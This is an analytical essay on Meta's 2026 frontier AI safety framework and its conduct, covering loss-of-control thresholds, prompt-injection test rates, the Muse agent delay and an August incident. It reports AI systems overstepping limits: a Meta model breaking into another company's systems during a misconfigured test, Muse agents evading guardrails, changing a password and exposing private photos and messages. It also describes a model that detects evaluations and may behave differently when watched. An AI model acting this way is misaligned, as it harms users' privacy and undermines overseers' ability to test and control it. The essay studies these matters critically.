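| What makes a model critical | It would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate that risk |
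| When development may go on | Meta has identified adequate mitigations or has re-rated the model | Risks are "within acceptable levels" (table), or validated safeguards reduce them to moderate or lower (main text) |
| Access to a critical model's weights | A small number of experts | "Heightened access controls" |
| Label at the high level | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Dangers covered | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
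| Who rates the model | Unnamed senior leaders | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk |

#### What became weaker

In 2025 Meta wrote that if a model reached the critical level and Meta could not mitigate the risk, it would "stop development and implement the measures" in its table. In the corresponding sentence in 2026, Meta promises only to implement the measures. The table's measure for development is to proceed "only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels", but Meta does not define "acceptable", which leaves it room to accept a lot of risk under pressure from competitors.

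In 2025 Meta wrote that it would consider both benefits and risks for models below the critical level, which suggested that benefits would not justify a critical-level model. The new text also drops this limit, so Meta could in principle count any model's expected benefits when deciding whether its risks are acceptable.

The text below the table sets a stricter rule. If a model is critical, Meta "will only continue development" once it has completed its risk assessments and has defined, implemented and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The change log at the end of the document gives the same standard. If Meta follows this rule rather than the looser wording of the table, it would still have to stop development when these conditions aren't met. The requirement would even be firmer than before, since the safeguards now have to work. Meta also dropped the step in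 which it re-rates a model by adding scenarios, though it can still revise the framework and reassess models under the new version.

It is unclear which of the two rules Meta would apply in a dispute. People who wanted to continue development would quote the table. The main text is the better reading because it is more specific and appears twice, but Meta could remove the doubt by putting "moderate or lower" in the table's rule for development, as it did for deployment.

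#### What became stronger

A model "substantially contributes" to an outcome if it is a material factor in it. That is a much lower bar than being indispensable, and it covers the group in the example above whose chance rose from 0.5% to 5%. Version 2 applies this test to harm that a model causes while the company is still developing it, a danger the first version barely considered. For chemical and biological weapons, Meta says this could happen if someone steals the model's weights, someone inside the company misuses the model, or the model acts on its own.

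The Hugging Face break-in three months later was this kind of harm. A rule based on a model's planned deployment, like the 2025 one, is a poor guide to such cases.

Meta's rule about critical risk from deployment still contains the phrase "uniquely enable", but Meta has extended the rule to cover new catastrophic risks that the company cannot estimate or bound with current methods.

Version 2 also makes it harder for Meta to treat a model as low-risk because rivals' models can do the same things. The 2025 text considered only outcomes that people could not bring about with existing tools. Version 2 uses a baseline of existing tools *without* general-purpose AI, and its cyber scenarios compare the model with a world without frontier AI. However, Meta's definition of an uplift study still gives the control group existing AI models.

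More models also fall under the policy. The glossary of Meta's 2025 document restricted "frontier AI" to models that exceed the most advanced ones, although the introduction said "match or exceed". Under the glossary's wording, a Meta model that only equalled the best rival model was exempt. The 2026 definition includes any new model likely to be more capable than Meta's earlier models in any of the dangerous areas, and any model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. This may be the most important change for a company that is catching up.

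#### Loss of control

Version 2 adds loss of control, which Meta defines as a situation in which people lose, and cannot feasibly regain, the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system with significant influence on the world. Meta looks at two abilities a company needs to stay in control, assessing a model before deployment and monitoring it afterwards, and doesn't try to list the disasters that might follow if control were lost.

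Testing has two stages. A model reaches the second if, for example, it can consistently complete software tasks that take a professional two hours or more, or can pursue a side task that conflicts with its main task without doing the main task much worse. In the second stage, Meta examines whether the model can do the research of a senior engineer who improves AI at Meta, or whether AI progress is accelerating well beyond its historical rate. Meta suggests that one sign of acceleration would be models mastering new benchmarks in several fields within six months of publication, and doing so for at least two recent benchmarks in each field within 18 months.

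One of the scenarios behind these tests in Meta's policy is that AI development speeds up so much that new capabilities appear faster than the company can evaluate them. This is close to Amodei's reason for pacing the frontier. If Meta found that a model in development contributed substantially to this scenario, it would have to hold the model back until safeguards worked. It could then fall behind in self-improvement, the disadvantage Zuckerberg warned of in August.

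The rules are less developed for the kind of failure that made news that summer. Meta listed losing the ability to contain an AI system, including a model that copies its own weights out of the company during testing, as an "emerging" risk. It considered the methods for evaluating such risks too immature to include them, so they do not trigger a rating. An escape like OpenAI's would matter under the framework only if it counted as a cyberattack and could cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss.

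#### Why strict security stops the work

In Version 2, Meta argues that development cannot simply continue at the critical level. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, has the model, so the obvious way to protect a very dangerous model is to let hardly anyone near its weights. But training a model takes a large team, whose members start runs, examine saved versions and build tools around them. Meta concludes that such strict security is "functionally incompatible" with active development.

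On this account, security restrictions halt development whether or not anyone orders a halt. Meta restricts access to the weights, ordinary work on the model stops, and a small group tries to make it safe. Development resumes only if the safeguards pass. This fits poorly with the label "Develop with Mitigations", which suggests that work continues under supervision.

It also depends on Meta restricting access. The policy no longer limits access to "a small number of experts", and Meta promises the new access controls only as far as they are technically feasible and "commercially practicable". If Meta decided that excluding most of its engineers was not commercially practicable, the incompatibility would never arise. The 2025 version qualified its protection against hacking in the same way. Both versions apply the qualification to critical models but not to high-risk ones, although critical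 models would be the most attractive to thieves.

### One model under both versions

Suppose Meta trains a model that helps a criminal gang of ordinary skill break into a hospital group's network in a week. Without the model, the gang would need three months and would probably fail. The uplift is large, but the model does not uniquely enable the attack, because the gang still has to make some of the decisions and the best criminal teams already carry out such attacks without AI.

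Under version 1.1, the rating would have depended first on how well the hospitals protect their network, because the scenario described a fully patched target with state-of-the-art defences. If the model worked only against networks with ordinary weaknesses, Meta could have rated it moderate and released it. If it worked against a well-defended network, Meta would have rated it high. A core research team could have continued development, but Meta could not have released the model outside the company until mitigations reduced the risk to moderate. The promise to stop development would not have applied, because the best criminal teams can carry out such attacks without the model.

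In version 2, the target has only the security typical of organisations of its kind, and the attack does not have to be fully automatic. The hospital break-in qualifies if it causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. Because the model is a material factor, its risk level is by definition at least high.

Meta's tests for that rating begin with simple hacking exercises, in which the model has to find a text string hidden in a vulnerable system. Meta uses a measure called pass@10, the chance that a model solves a task at least once in ten attempts. If a model reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high and does not deploy it until harder tests are complete. This first test is sensitive, because a model with about a 13% chance of success on each attempt has a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in ten (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75).

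The harder tests require more than the definition does. In Meta's example, the model has to complete an entire attack on a corporate-sized network without setting off an alarm. A model that needs help from the gang might fail this test and be rated moderate, even though it makes the attack far easier. Meta presents the test as an example, so its staff could still rate the model high, as they should under the definition.

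Whether development may continue depends on what could go wrong before release. If only customers could use the model to cause harm, it stays rated high risk and training may continue. If the model could attack real networks during testing, or thieves could plausibly steal it, continued development could substantially contribute to the threat scenario, so the model is rated critical and development must stop.

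| | Version 1.1 | Version 2, if harm could come only after deployment | Version 2, if harm could come during development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | High (moderate if it works only against ordinary defences) | High | Critical |
| May development go on? | Yes, in a core research team | Yes, with tighter access to the weights | Only if validated safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| May Meta release it? | Not outside the company until mitigations reduce the risk to moderate | Only with validated mitigations that reduce the risk to moderate or lower | Only with validated mitigations that reduce the risk to moderate or lower |

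So only the version that omits the words "stop development" could stop this model's development. But Meta gives no example of a test that separates high from critical risk in cybersecurity. Two officials would have to decide whether theft or an escape was likely enough to matter, and that would determine whether a large training run continued.

Mitigation would also be much harder if Meta wanted to publish the model's weights, because people who download them can train the refusals away. Version 2 requires Meta to test against adversaries who can do this. In practice, a high rating probably rules out an open release.

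### Who decides, and who would find out

The 2025 framework left decisions to "a leadership team" and "senior-level decision-makers". In version 2, Meta makes the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk responsible for rating each model before mitigations. According to one passage, either of them may then ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve deployment, but according to another, deployment needs the Chief AI Officer's approval. He supervises the director, so his view would presumably prevail.

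Naming the people is an improvement, because outsiders know whom to hold responsible. But the Chief AI Officer is Alexandr Wang, whose main job is to make Meta's models competitive. A critical rating would require him to interrupt his own project. The director in July 2026 was Summer Yue, who signed the employees' letter on pacing, but her superior makes the final decision.

The person with final authority over safety often also wants the product released. As of late 2025, OpenAI's policy gave its chief executive or his delegate the final decision on deployment, including whether to accept the remaining risk. At Meta, the arrangement also affects complaints. Version 2 of its framework lets employees report breaches, anonymously if they wish, and protects them from retaliation. All reports go to the company's internal governance function, the director and the Chief AI Officer, Wang, so Wang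 would receive any complaint that he had ignored a critical rating.

Meta's board oversees the company's compliance in general, but the independent directors' new power over safety criteria covers only releases.

The public would also learn little about a halt. Meta now promises to publish a "preparedness report" with each open or closed release, covering its tests, its ratings, the remaining risk and the reasons for deployment. These are substantial commitments that the first version of the policy lacked, but they would not cover a model that Meta rated critical and never released. For models in internal use, Meta promises regular assessments and, "as appropriate", a summary for the authorities. Outsiders might learn whether Meta had kept its promise to stop only from a leak or an incident.

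### Meta's reasons for the design

Meta bases its thresholds on the catastrophes it wants to prevent, while other companies mostly base theirs on what a model can do. Meta gave several reasons for this in 2025. Capabilities change quickly, but the disasters people fear stay much the same, so thresholds tied to those disasters should last longer. A capability can serve good and bad purposes, so a company that reacts to the capability alone will overstate the risk and hold back useful models. Starting from outcomes also lets the company concentrate on the most urgent dangers rather than theoretical ones that its technology may never pose.

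The drawback is that Meta has to predict a chain of events before it can rate a model. It is fairly easy to measure whether a model solves a hacking exercise, but whether the model would be a material factor in a financial disaster depends on attackers, defenders and luck. In 2025 Meta acknowledged that the science of evaluation was too weak for definite numbers and left the assessment to expert judgement. It added test scores in 2026, which moved it some way towards the capability thresholds it had passed over, and closer to the Seoul requirement that people can assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

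Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), a post published the day after version 2, called the new framework "significantly updated and more rigorous". It mentioned the wider range of risks, stronger decisions about deployment and the new reports. It did not mention the change that matters most to anyone who relied on the 2025 promise, the removal of the label "Stop development". The framework's change log records the removal but gives no reason for it, although the Seoul commitments ask companies to publish their reasons when their approach changes, and Meta promises in version 2 that its updates will include a justification.

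Meta could reasonably have justified the change by pointing to its definition of development as training, fine-tuning and evaluating a model. Read literally, a stop to development would have prevented the tests that show whether a model is safe, as well as the fine-tuning that Meta listed in 2025 among its methods for making one safe. "Develop with Mitigations" avoids that problem, although a sentence exempting safety work would have done so too.

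The law may have given Meta another motive. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Once a broken promise can have legal consequences, a company has reason to prefer commitments that are hard to break. A court could tell more easily whether Meta had stopped development than whether a risk was "acceptable". Meta may also have wanted more freedom to continue. The documents are consistent with all of these explanations.

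### How it compares with other companies' policies

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies that twelve companies had published by December 2025. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of them, those of Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, G42, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Nine policies, including Meta's, had conditions for halting deployment. METR checked whether each policy contained an element but did not grade how strict it was, so a halt that applied only to a uniquely dangerous model counted the same as a broader one.

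The excerpts METR collected show how much companies' policies on stopping differ. Microsoft promised that if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate, it would pause development and deployment until better methods existed, whether or not the model was unique. OpenAI said it would halt further development of a model at its critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's policy at that time also covered other models. If the company could not meet the security standard that one model required, it would not train models of comparable or greater capability. The halt in Meta's 2025 policy left the company free to start on a successor, and the new wording also refers only to the model that has been rated.

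In the same comparison, Meta's first framework was one of four policies out of twelve that did not cover automated AI research, autonomous models or loss of control. Meta added a section on loss of control in version 2, four months after the comparison. Version 2 would probably still count as a policy with conditions for a halt, because of the stricter rule in its main text.

METR also quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories agree to proceed with development only if they determine the systemic risks to be "acceptable". Meta's table uses almost the same wording but gives no criteria for "acceptable", whereas the code requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and to judge acceptability by them.

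The few numbers Meta has published are not especially demanding. As an example of adequate safeguards against biological misuse, Meta suggests that a model should refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the requests in a test called BioTIER, and 40% when users try known tricks to get around the safeguards. A model could therefore pass while giving unsafe answers to one request in five, or three in five when users try those tricks. xAI set a limit of answering fewer than one restricted question in twenty on its own biology and chemistry test. The two tests contain different questions, so the gap between the companies' standards may be smaller than it appears.

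Both companies also use MASK, a test of whether a model is honest. xAI requires a dishonesty rate below 50%, and Meta requires a score of at least 40%. Meta's score is probably the share of honest answers, in which case Meta tolerates more dishonesty than xAI. Meta describes all these figures as examples that it may revise, and says it may raise the standard for refusals if a model or its deployment is riskier.

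### A third name

Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026), the October announcement of two new models, says that the company follows the standards of a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". Version 2 may therefore have been replaced by a third version, or only given a third title. The risk levels were still in use. Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) reported that Meta could not rule out a high risk of chemical and biological misuse without safeguards, but judged the risk moderate or lower with them. Under the April rules, a high rating restricts deployment but lets development continue, so these models did not test the promise to stop.

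## What Meta has done when safety and speed conflicted

Meta promises to halt development only for models at the critical level, and no Meta model is publicly known to have reached it. The available evidence of how Meta acts comes from smaller conflicts in 2026, when it had to choose between releasing something quickly and spending longer to make it safe. Zuckerberg cites the delay of the Muse agent as an example.

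### The Muse delay

Muse acts for users in the apps they connect to it, such as email, calendar and payments. Meta modelled it on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that an Austrian programmer released in November 2025. Nat Friedman, Meta's head of AI products, demonstrated Muse to the board in February 2026. Meta had a releasable version by April, according to The Indian Express, citing Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products. NDTV's *Meta's New AI Agent Can Access Others Apps To Send Emails* reported that Shah told Reuters Meta put off the April release to make the agent more secure. Muse came out in the United States on 8 September, about five months later, which is consistent with Zuckerberg's "several months".

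| 2026 | The Muse agent | Meta's models |
|---|---|---|
| April | Meta postpones the release | Muse Spark released |
| June | Meta hires the founders of an AI security firm | |
| July | Still held back | Muse Spark 1.1, Muse Image and Muse Video released |
| August | Zuckerberg declares it ready, according to three unnamed people | Meta discloses that a model broke into another company |
| 2 September | Still held back | Muse Spark 1.3 released |
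| 8 September | Released | |

Part of the five months may have been ordinary testing. Roya News' *Meta Developing Advanced AI Assistant for Users* relayed a report by The Information that Meta expected to finish internal tests of its agent by the end of June. Meta may have set that schedule because of the April postponement, or it may have planned a summer of tests all along.

In tests with employees, the agent sometimes disobeyed commands or led people to buy from fraudulent websites, and it once changed a user's password without permission. Meta also knew of the danger from an incident in February, when an OpenClaw agent kept deleting the emails of Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment and risk, and she had to run to her computer to stop it.

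Meta's main remedy was a separate system called Sentinel. When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or asks the user. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Meta's executives worried that users would start approving steps by reflex if they had to approve every small one, so Muse asks only about the more sensitive steps. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) reported that in June Meta also hired Virtue AI's founders, Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, to strengthen the security of its agents.

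#### Did the agent become safer?

The best evidence that it did comes from Meta's tests of the underlying models. An agent that reads emails and web pages is exposed to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a text and the model obeys them. In Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, such attacks succeeded 11.7% of the time on a test called AgentDojo, against 0.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. An agent built on that model would have been easy to hijack. In Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, published on 9 July 2026, the rate for the new version was 0.7%. On a second test, run by the outside firm GraySwan, the rate fell from 6.1% to 0.3%.

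These large gains support the claim that Meta used the time for safety. They also came from a newer model, so Meta made its agent safer by continuing to develop, as LeCun would have predicted. A halt to training would have prevented this, but Amodei's slowdown would not have, because it leaves room for safety training.

Some faults remained after the delay. In the week of the launch, employees reported that Muse had uploaded sensitive information without permission. One described an agent that was asked to identify toys in birthday party pictures, got around its guardrails, and exposed a person's private iCloud photos. Later, Muse gave a user's address to a seller on Facebook Marketplace, and in another case it read someone's private text messages without permission. Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people had used Muse in its first six weeks, so a handful of known failures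 could mean a low failure rate, but nobody has published that rate.

#### How the delay ended

Meta says it delayed Muse over safety, and so do three people who knew of a private meeting in August and spoke to reporters without permission. Their account embarrasses Zuckerberg, so they had little reason to invent a flattering motive for the delay.

They disagree with Meta about how it ended. They say Zuckerberg called in Wang and Friedman because Instinct, a 14-person start-up, had an agent that was quickly becoming popular, and that he said Muse was ready despite the risks. Meta denies that Instinct was the reason. Shah said the security work had let Muse "cross the threshold" of the company's minimum requirements for safety, privacy, performance and other measures. Without the figures, outsiders cannot tell whether Muse had improved enough to meet the threshold or Meta had lowered it. If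 the three people are right, Zuckerberg made the decision in the same month that he wrote that it was in nobody's interest for him to decide such things alone.

#### Why this was not a pause

Meta held back one product while it trained and released several models. It lost some months of users and subscriptions because of the delay, but it would have lost ground to OpenAI and Anthropic if it had halted development.

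Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, himself distinguished the Muse delay from a pause, perhaps without meaning to. On 2 September, when Meta had been holding Muse back for nearly five months, he told Axios, "We have not yet had to pause" (*Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues*, 2026). He added that Meta had increased its investment in safety to avoid hitting any "guardrails". Two weeks later, Meta's chief executive nevertheless cited the delay in an argument about pausing.

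### How Meta rated Muse Spark

Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's Meta Superintelligence Labs, was also the first that Meta released under its April framework. Meta announced the framework and a safety report on launch day, 8 April, but the report is dated 28 April. Meta either published it after launch or has revised it since.

Meta rated the model high risk for chemical and biological weapons before mitigations, and "moderate or lower" after them. It rated cybersecurity and loss of control moderate or lower from the start. No rating was critical, so the rule about stopping did not apply.

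#### The tests behind the ratings

For chemical and biological weapons, Meta first tested skills with both good and harmful uses, such as troubleshooting a failed laboratory procedure. On some of these, Muse Spark did substantially better than human experts. Meta then tested "bottlenecks", the steps a real attacker would find hardest. The table compares Muse Spark's scores with those of the strongest of three openly downloadable models Meta tested.

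| Bottleneck test | Muse Spark | Strongest open model |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 |
| Carrying out an operation | 92.0 | 92.0 |

An attacker could get about as much help from an AI model that is free to download. Under the 2025 framework, Meta might have used that to argue for a moderate rating. The April version's baseline excludes general-purpose AI, which made a high rating hard to avoid, so in this case the new text made Meta stricter in practice.

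The mitigations were refusals, systems to detect users who persist in dangerous requests, and monitoring of long-term behaviour. With them, the assistant refused 98.0% of the requests on BioTIER, well above the framework's example of 80%. Meta's comparison with other companies slightly favours Meta, because it tested its own finished product but reached rivals' models through interfaces that may lack the safeguards of their apps.

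Caution also made Meta's assistant worse for users, which suggests that pleasing them was not the company's only concern. The faster version of the assistant refused 30.3% of harmless questions about cybersecurity, while the bare model refused 11.0%.

Muse Spark was behind its rivals in cybersecurity. It solved 65.4% of the challenges in the Cybench benchmark, while Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93.0%. *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, an evaluation by Irregular, an outside firm that tests models for several laboratories, found that the model solved four of six hard or expert-level exercises at least once but could not complete an attack from start to finish. On loss of control, Meta judged that the model could not do the sustained, creative research that would speed up AI development beyond anyone's ability to evaluate it, and that it struggled to pursue a hidden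 aim while doing its main task.

#### Weak points

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Muse Spark recognised it was being tested more often than any model Apollo had examined before. A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. Meta investigated and found an effect on behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities. It conceded in a footnote that a sufficiently sophisticated model could manage its answers to make a whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioural tests alone could not rule this out. Meta was less careful in its launch-day announcement, where it claimed that the evaluations "confirm" the model lacks the autonomy to pose such risks.

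Meta also put off a full assessment of one of its three biological and chemical outcomes, the development of new kinds of biological weapon by highly skilled groups. It thought the model might pose similar risks there, but judged the other two outcomes more relevant to a chatbot available only in Meta's own apps. That order makes sense if the danger comes from customers, but it fits less well with the April framework's concern about theft and misuse during development. The report's risk summary does not rate those risks separately.

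Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, on a variant that reasons for longer, also first identified possible high risk and then rated the risk "moderate or lower". The July report on Muse Spark 1.1 did the same, but Cybench scores had risen from 65.4% to 92.9% in three months, and Meta could no longer rule out high risk in cybersecurity before mitigations. It still released the model, with safeguards, and opened it to outside developers for the first time.

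Each of these reports ends with an acceptable rating, as one would expect when Meta publishes them only for models it releases.

### The August break-in

On 5 August Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's online service during a cybersecurity test. Irregular, which was running the test, had misconfigured the environment and left it connected to the internet. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Meta learned of the breach from Irregular and that Meta named neither the model nor the victim. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) reports that The Information's sources identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and said it had changed the other company's internal systems.

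This was milder than OpenAI's incident because Meta's model did not have to break out of a closed environment. Pardesi and Dey (2026), in *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company*, quote an Irregular spokesperson who said there had been no "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". Irregular called it the same fault that Anthropic had disclosed the week before. In Anthropic's cases, the models were told to complete an exercise in a simulated network and mistook the real systems they found for part of it. If the same happened at Meta, the model was mistaken about where it was, and the incident is poor evidence that it wanted to escape.

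The incident is better evidence about Meta's controls. Meta had rated this model's hacking ability as possibly high without safeguards, but its safeguards mostly involved refusing customers' requests or monitoring customers, which does little in a test designed to measure what a model can do. The model had also scored only 0.5% on a benchmark of complete multi-step attacks, but a low score on hard targets does not mean that easy ones are safe. The model still got into a real company, presumably because the company's defences were weaker than the benchmark's.

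#### What Congress asked

The best-known letter to Meta about the incident came from Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Democrat from Delaware, who wrote to Zuckerberg on 7 August (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). She asked for a time-stamped account of the breach, the model's full instructions, the name of whoever may approve tests with reduced safeguards, and whether Meta staff had monitored the test as it ran. She also asked whether any Meta model had gained unauthorised access before. She gave Meta until 7 September to answer.

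Blunt Rochester's letter overstates one point when it describes "successful efforts" by several companies' models to gain internet access. According to both Meta and Irregular, Meta's model needed no effort to gain it. Her strongest questions are about monitoring, because Meta learned of the break-in from its contractor. She did not ask whether Meta had stopped any training or testing.

In a separate letter, three House Democrats, Josh Gottheimer, Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee, asked the heads of five AI companies, including Meta, for a complete list of their models' attempts to reach outside systems. The deadline was 2 October, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD, yapay zeka şirketlerinden yetkisiz sistem ihlallerini talep etti*. In August, Meta had promised a "full retrospective". Neither the retrospective nor an answer to the senator appears to be public.

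#### Did Meta stop anything?

Wang said it did not. He spoke four weeks after the disclosure, on the day Meta released Muse Spark 1.3, and Axios contrasted Meta with other leading labs on this point. The only restriction mentioned that day was small. A version of the model that reasons for longer would follow after more safety tests.

After a badly configured test at a contractor, it would have been odd to halt training but proportionate to stop all such tests until somebody had checked every environment. Meta may have stopped the tests without calling it a pause, in which case one would expect to read about it in the promised retrospective.

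### Money and computing power

In September, Zuckerberg said Meta was already keeping his pledge to devote most of its computing power to serving people, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

A month later Meta raised the lower end of its planned capital spending for 2026 from $130 billion to $135 billion and kept the upper end at $145 billion, according to NDTV Profit (2026). The total combines buildings and equipment for AI with those for the social networks and advertising. It does not show how Meta divides its computers between answering users, training models and research, so outsiders cannot use it to check the pledge.

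At the midpoint of the range, $140 billion, a 30% share for everything other than serving people would come to $42 billion in one year. Meta could keep its pledge and still spend more on developing models than all but a few companies in the world can raise.

Meta may also find the pledge easier to keep without sacrificing anything. Each Muse agent has its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's data centres that keeps working when the user is away. Zuckerberg told investors in October that Muse had found its market and that the next phase was "focused on scaling it". If tens of millions of people run agents day and night, the share of computing power that serves people will rise with demand. That would be good for users, but it would not show that Meta had held back on research.

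### Rules from outside

In September 2026 Meta signed the voluntary White House accord, whose terms the government cannot enforce in court. In July 2025, however, Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, had announced that the company would not sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. He argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it.

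The code is voluntary too, but companies can use it to show that they comply with a law, and a European regulator can fine companies that break that law. No such law backs the accord. The code also asks for more detail, including measurable tiers of risk. Meta accepted the looser commitment and refused the stricter one. Its objection may still have been sincere, since a company can think one rule is badly written without opposing rules in general. But in August 2026 Zuckerberg also opposed an independent regulator for advanced models, and together the three decisions suggest that Meta prefers rules when it controls how they are applied.

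Although Meta refused the code, it must still follow the AI Act, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Meta has published one for Muse Spark. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin reviewed the summary in July 2026 and scored it 72 out of 100 for transparency and 48 for usefulness (AIAL, *Muse Spark*, 2026).

In the week of the break-in, the White House invited Meta and other companies to discuss another scheme, voluntary cybersecurity tests for advanced models. Officials told developers that the scheme would exempt models with downloadable weights, such as Meta's Llama, which nobody can withdraw after release.

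### Restraint, product delay or catching up

All of this is compatible with sincere restraint. Meta published an unfavourable rating of its own model, accepted an assistant that refuses too often, and spent months working on faults that it could have left for users to find. But restraint does not explain the August meeting, if the three people described it correctly, or the serious flaws that employees were still reporting in launch week.

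Ordinary product reasons explain the delay better. An agent that sends its owner to a fraudulent shop is a bad product, and most companies would fix it before selling it. Meta's release requirements covered the model's performance as well as safety. Muse also ran on Anthropic's models at first, and replacing them with Meta's own in the spring probably took engineering time. The delay supports Zuckerberg's view that commercial incentives produce safety, but only for faults that customers notice.

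The third explanation concerns Meta's place in the race. In April Kahn (2026) described Muse Spark as competitive with the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not ahead of them across the board, and in July Fortune (2026) described Meta's effort to catch up as accelerating. A limit on the speed of improvement hurts a company in this position because it preserves the leaders' advantage. A ceiling on capability would hurt less, since Meta could keep improving until it reached the ceiling. Delaying one product while training continues suits a follower because it can keep closing the gap.

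Meta may also have "not yet had to pause" because it has been behind its competitors. The first company to build a model with a dangerous ability is the first that has to decide whether to pause. Meta did not face that decision in April because Muse Spark's hacking scores were modest, but this was no longer the case by July.

Meta's delay was most likely a normal product delay that included a good deal of real safety work, and Meta probably opposes a coordinated slowdown largely because it is behind its competitors. Whether it would restrain its own development is unknown, because nothing on record has required it to.

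Better records could settle some of this. For Muse, it would help to have a list of the release requirements, with the date of every change, alongside the test results from April and August. If Meta fixed the requirements early and Muse met them before the meeting about Instinct, the competitor hardly influenced the release, but if Meta relaxed them after the meeting, it did. To check the pledge, an auditor could publish each quarter how much computing power went to users, training and AI research, using definitions Meta had stated in advance.

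Meta would show sincere restraint by making a decision that put it at a disadvantage and won it no customers, such as interrupting a training run while a rival was ahead, over a danger no user would have noticed. Another possible explanation for Zuckerberg's opposition to a coordinated freeze is that Meta was trying to catch up, since a freeze would favour whoever was leading at the time. If Meta took the lead and he still opposed a freeze, having been behind could not be the reason.

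## Do competition and liability make a company slow down in time?

Meta's conduct so far does not show whether a company will stop when it should. Zuckerberg claims that customers and courts give every laboratory enough reason to be careful, and economists and legal scholars have studied both incentives. Their work mostly supports him that these incentives push companies toward caution. It gives much less support to his claim that they are strong enough, especially against the largest and least visible dangers.

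### A race between two companies

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of competition to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

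A team values its own successful AI at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams each know how strong the other is, and the leader is ahead by d. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be while still winning.

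1. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety below s − d.
2. If the follower overtakes, its AI succeeds with a probability just under s − d, so that is also its payoff.
3. If the follower stays behind, the leader's AI succeeds with probability s, and the follower gets s(1 − e).
4. The follower therefore stays behind as long as s − d ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ d/e.

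Armstrong and colleagues find that the leader chooses s = d/e, or complete safety if d is at least as large as e.

With d = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. Either team would choose complete safety if it had no rival. The leader takes the risk only because the follower would otherwise overtake it.

A follower can therefore make the leader less safe just by catching up. In October 2026 Zuckerberg told the *Financial Times* that Meta's newest models had reached the frontier, according to *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026). If Meta's progress shrank the leaders' advantage from 0.2 to 0.05, their safety in this model would fall from 0.4 to 0.1.

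### Adding liability

Armstrong and colleagues did not include courts, but it is easy to extend their model to do so. Suppose a team that causes a disaster also has to pay damages D, expressed as a multiple of the prize. The follower still gets s(1 − e) if it stays behind, because it doesn't pay for the leader's disaster. If it overtakes, it now risks paying D with probability 1 − (s − d). It stays behind as long as

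(s − d) − (1 − s + d)D ≤ s(1 − e).

The highest safety the leader can choose is therefore

s = (d + D(1 + d)) / (D + e),

up to a maximum of 1. Setting D to zero gives back the original d/e. Complete safety requires D = e/d − 1. The table shows the results for e = 0.5.

| Leader's advantage (d) | Safety without liability | Safety if damages are half the prize | Damages needed for complete safety |
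|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 9 times the prize |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.5 times the prize |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.25 times the prize |

This result supports a good deal of Zuckerberg's argument. Nobody in the extended model has made an agreement or cares about the public, yet damages equal to half the prize double the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8.

But the damages that matter here are the ones the follower would have to pay. The leader cuts corners because the follower might overtake it recklessly, and liability helps by making that expensive for the follower. If courts could hold only the leader liable, damages of less than half the prize would leave its safety at 0.4. So although Zuckerberg says each laboratory can act alone, his argument about liability relies on courts imposing the same rule on everyone, and it gets weaker if they can't reach a serious rival.

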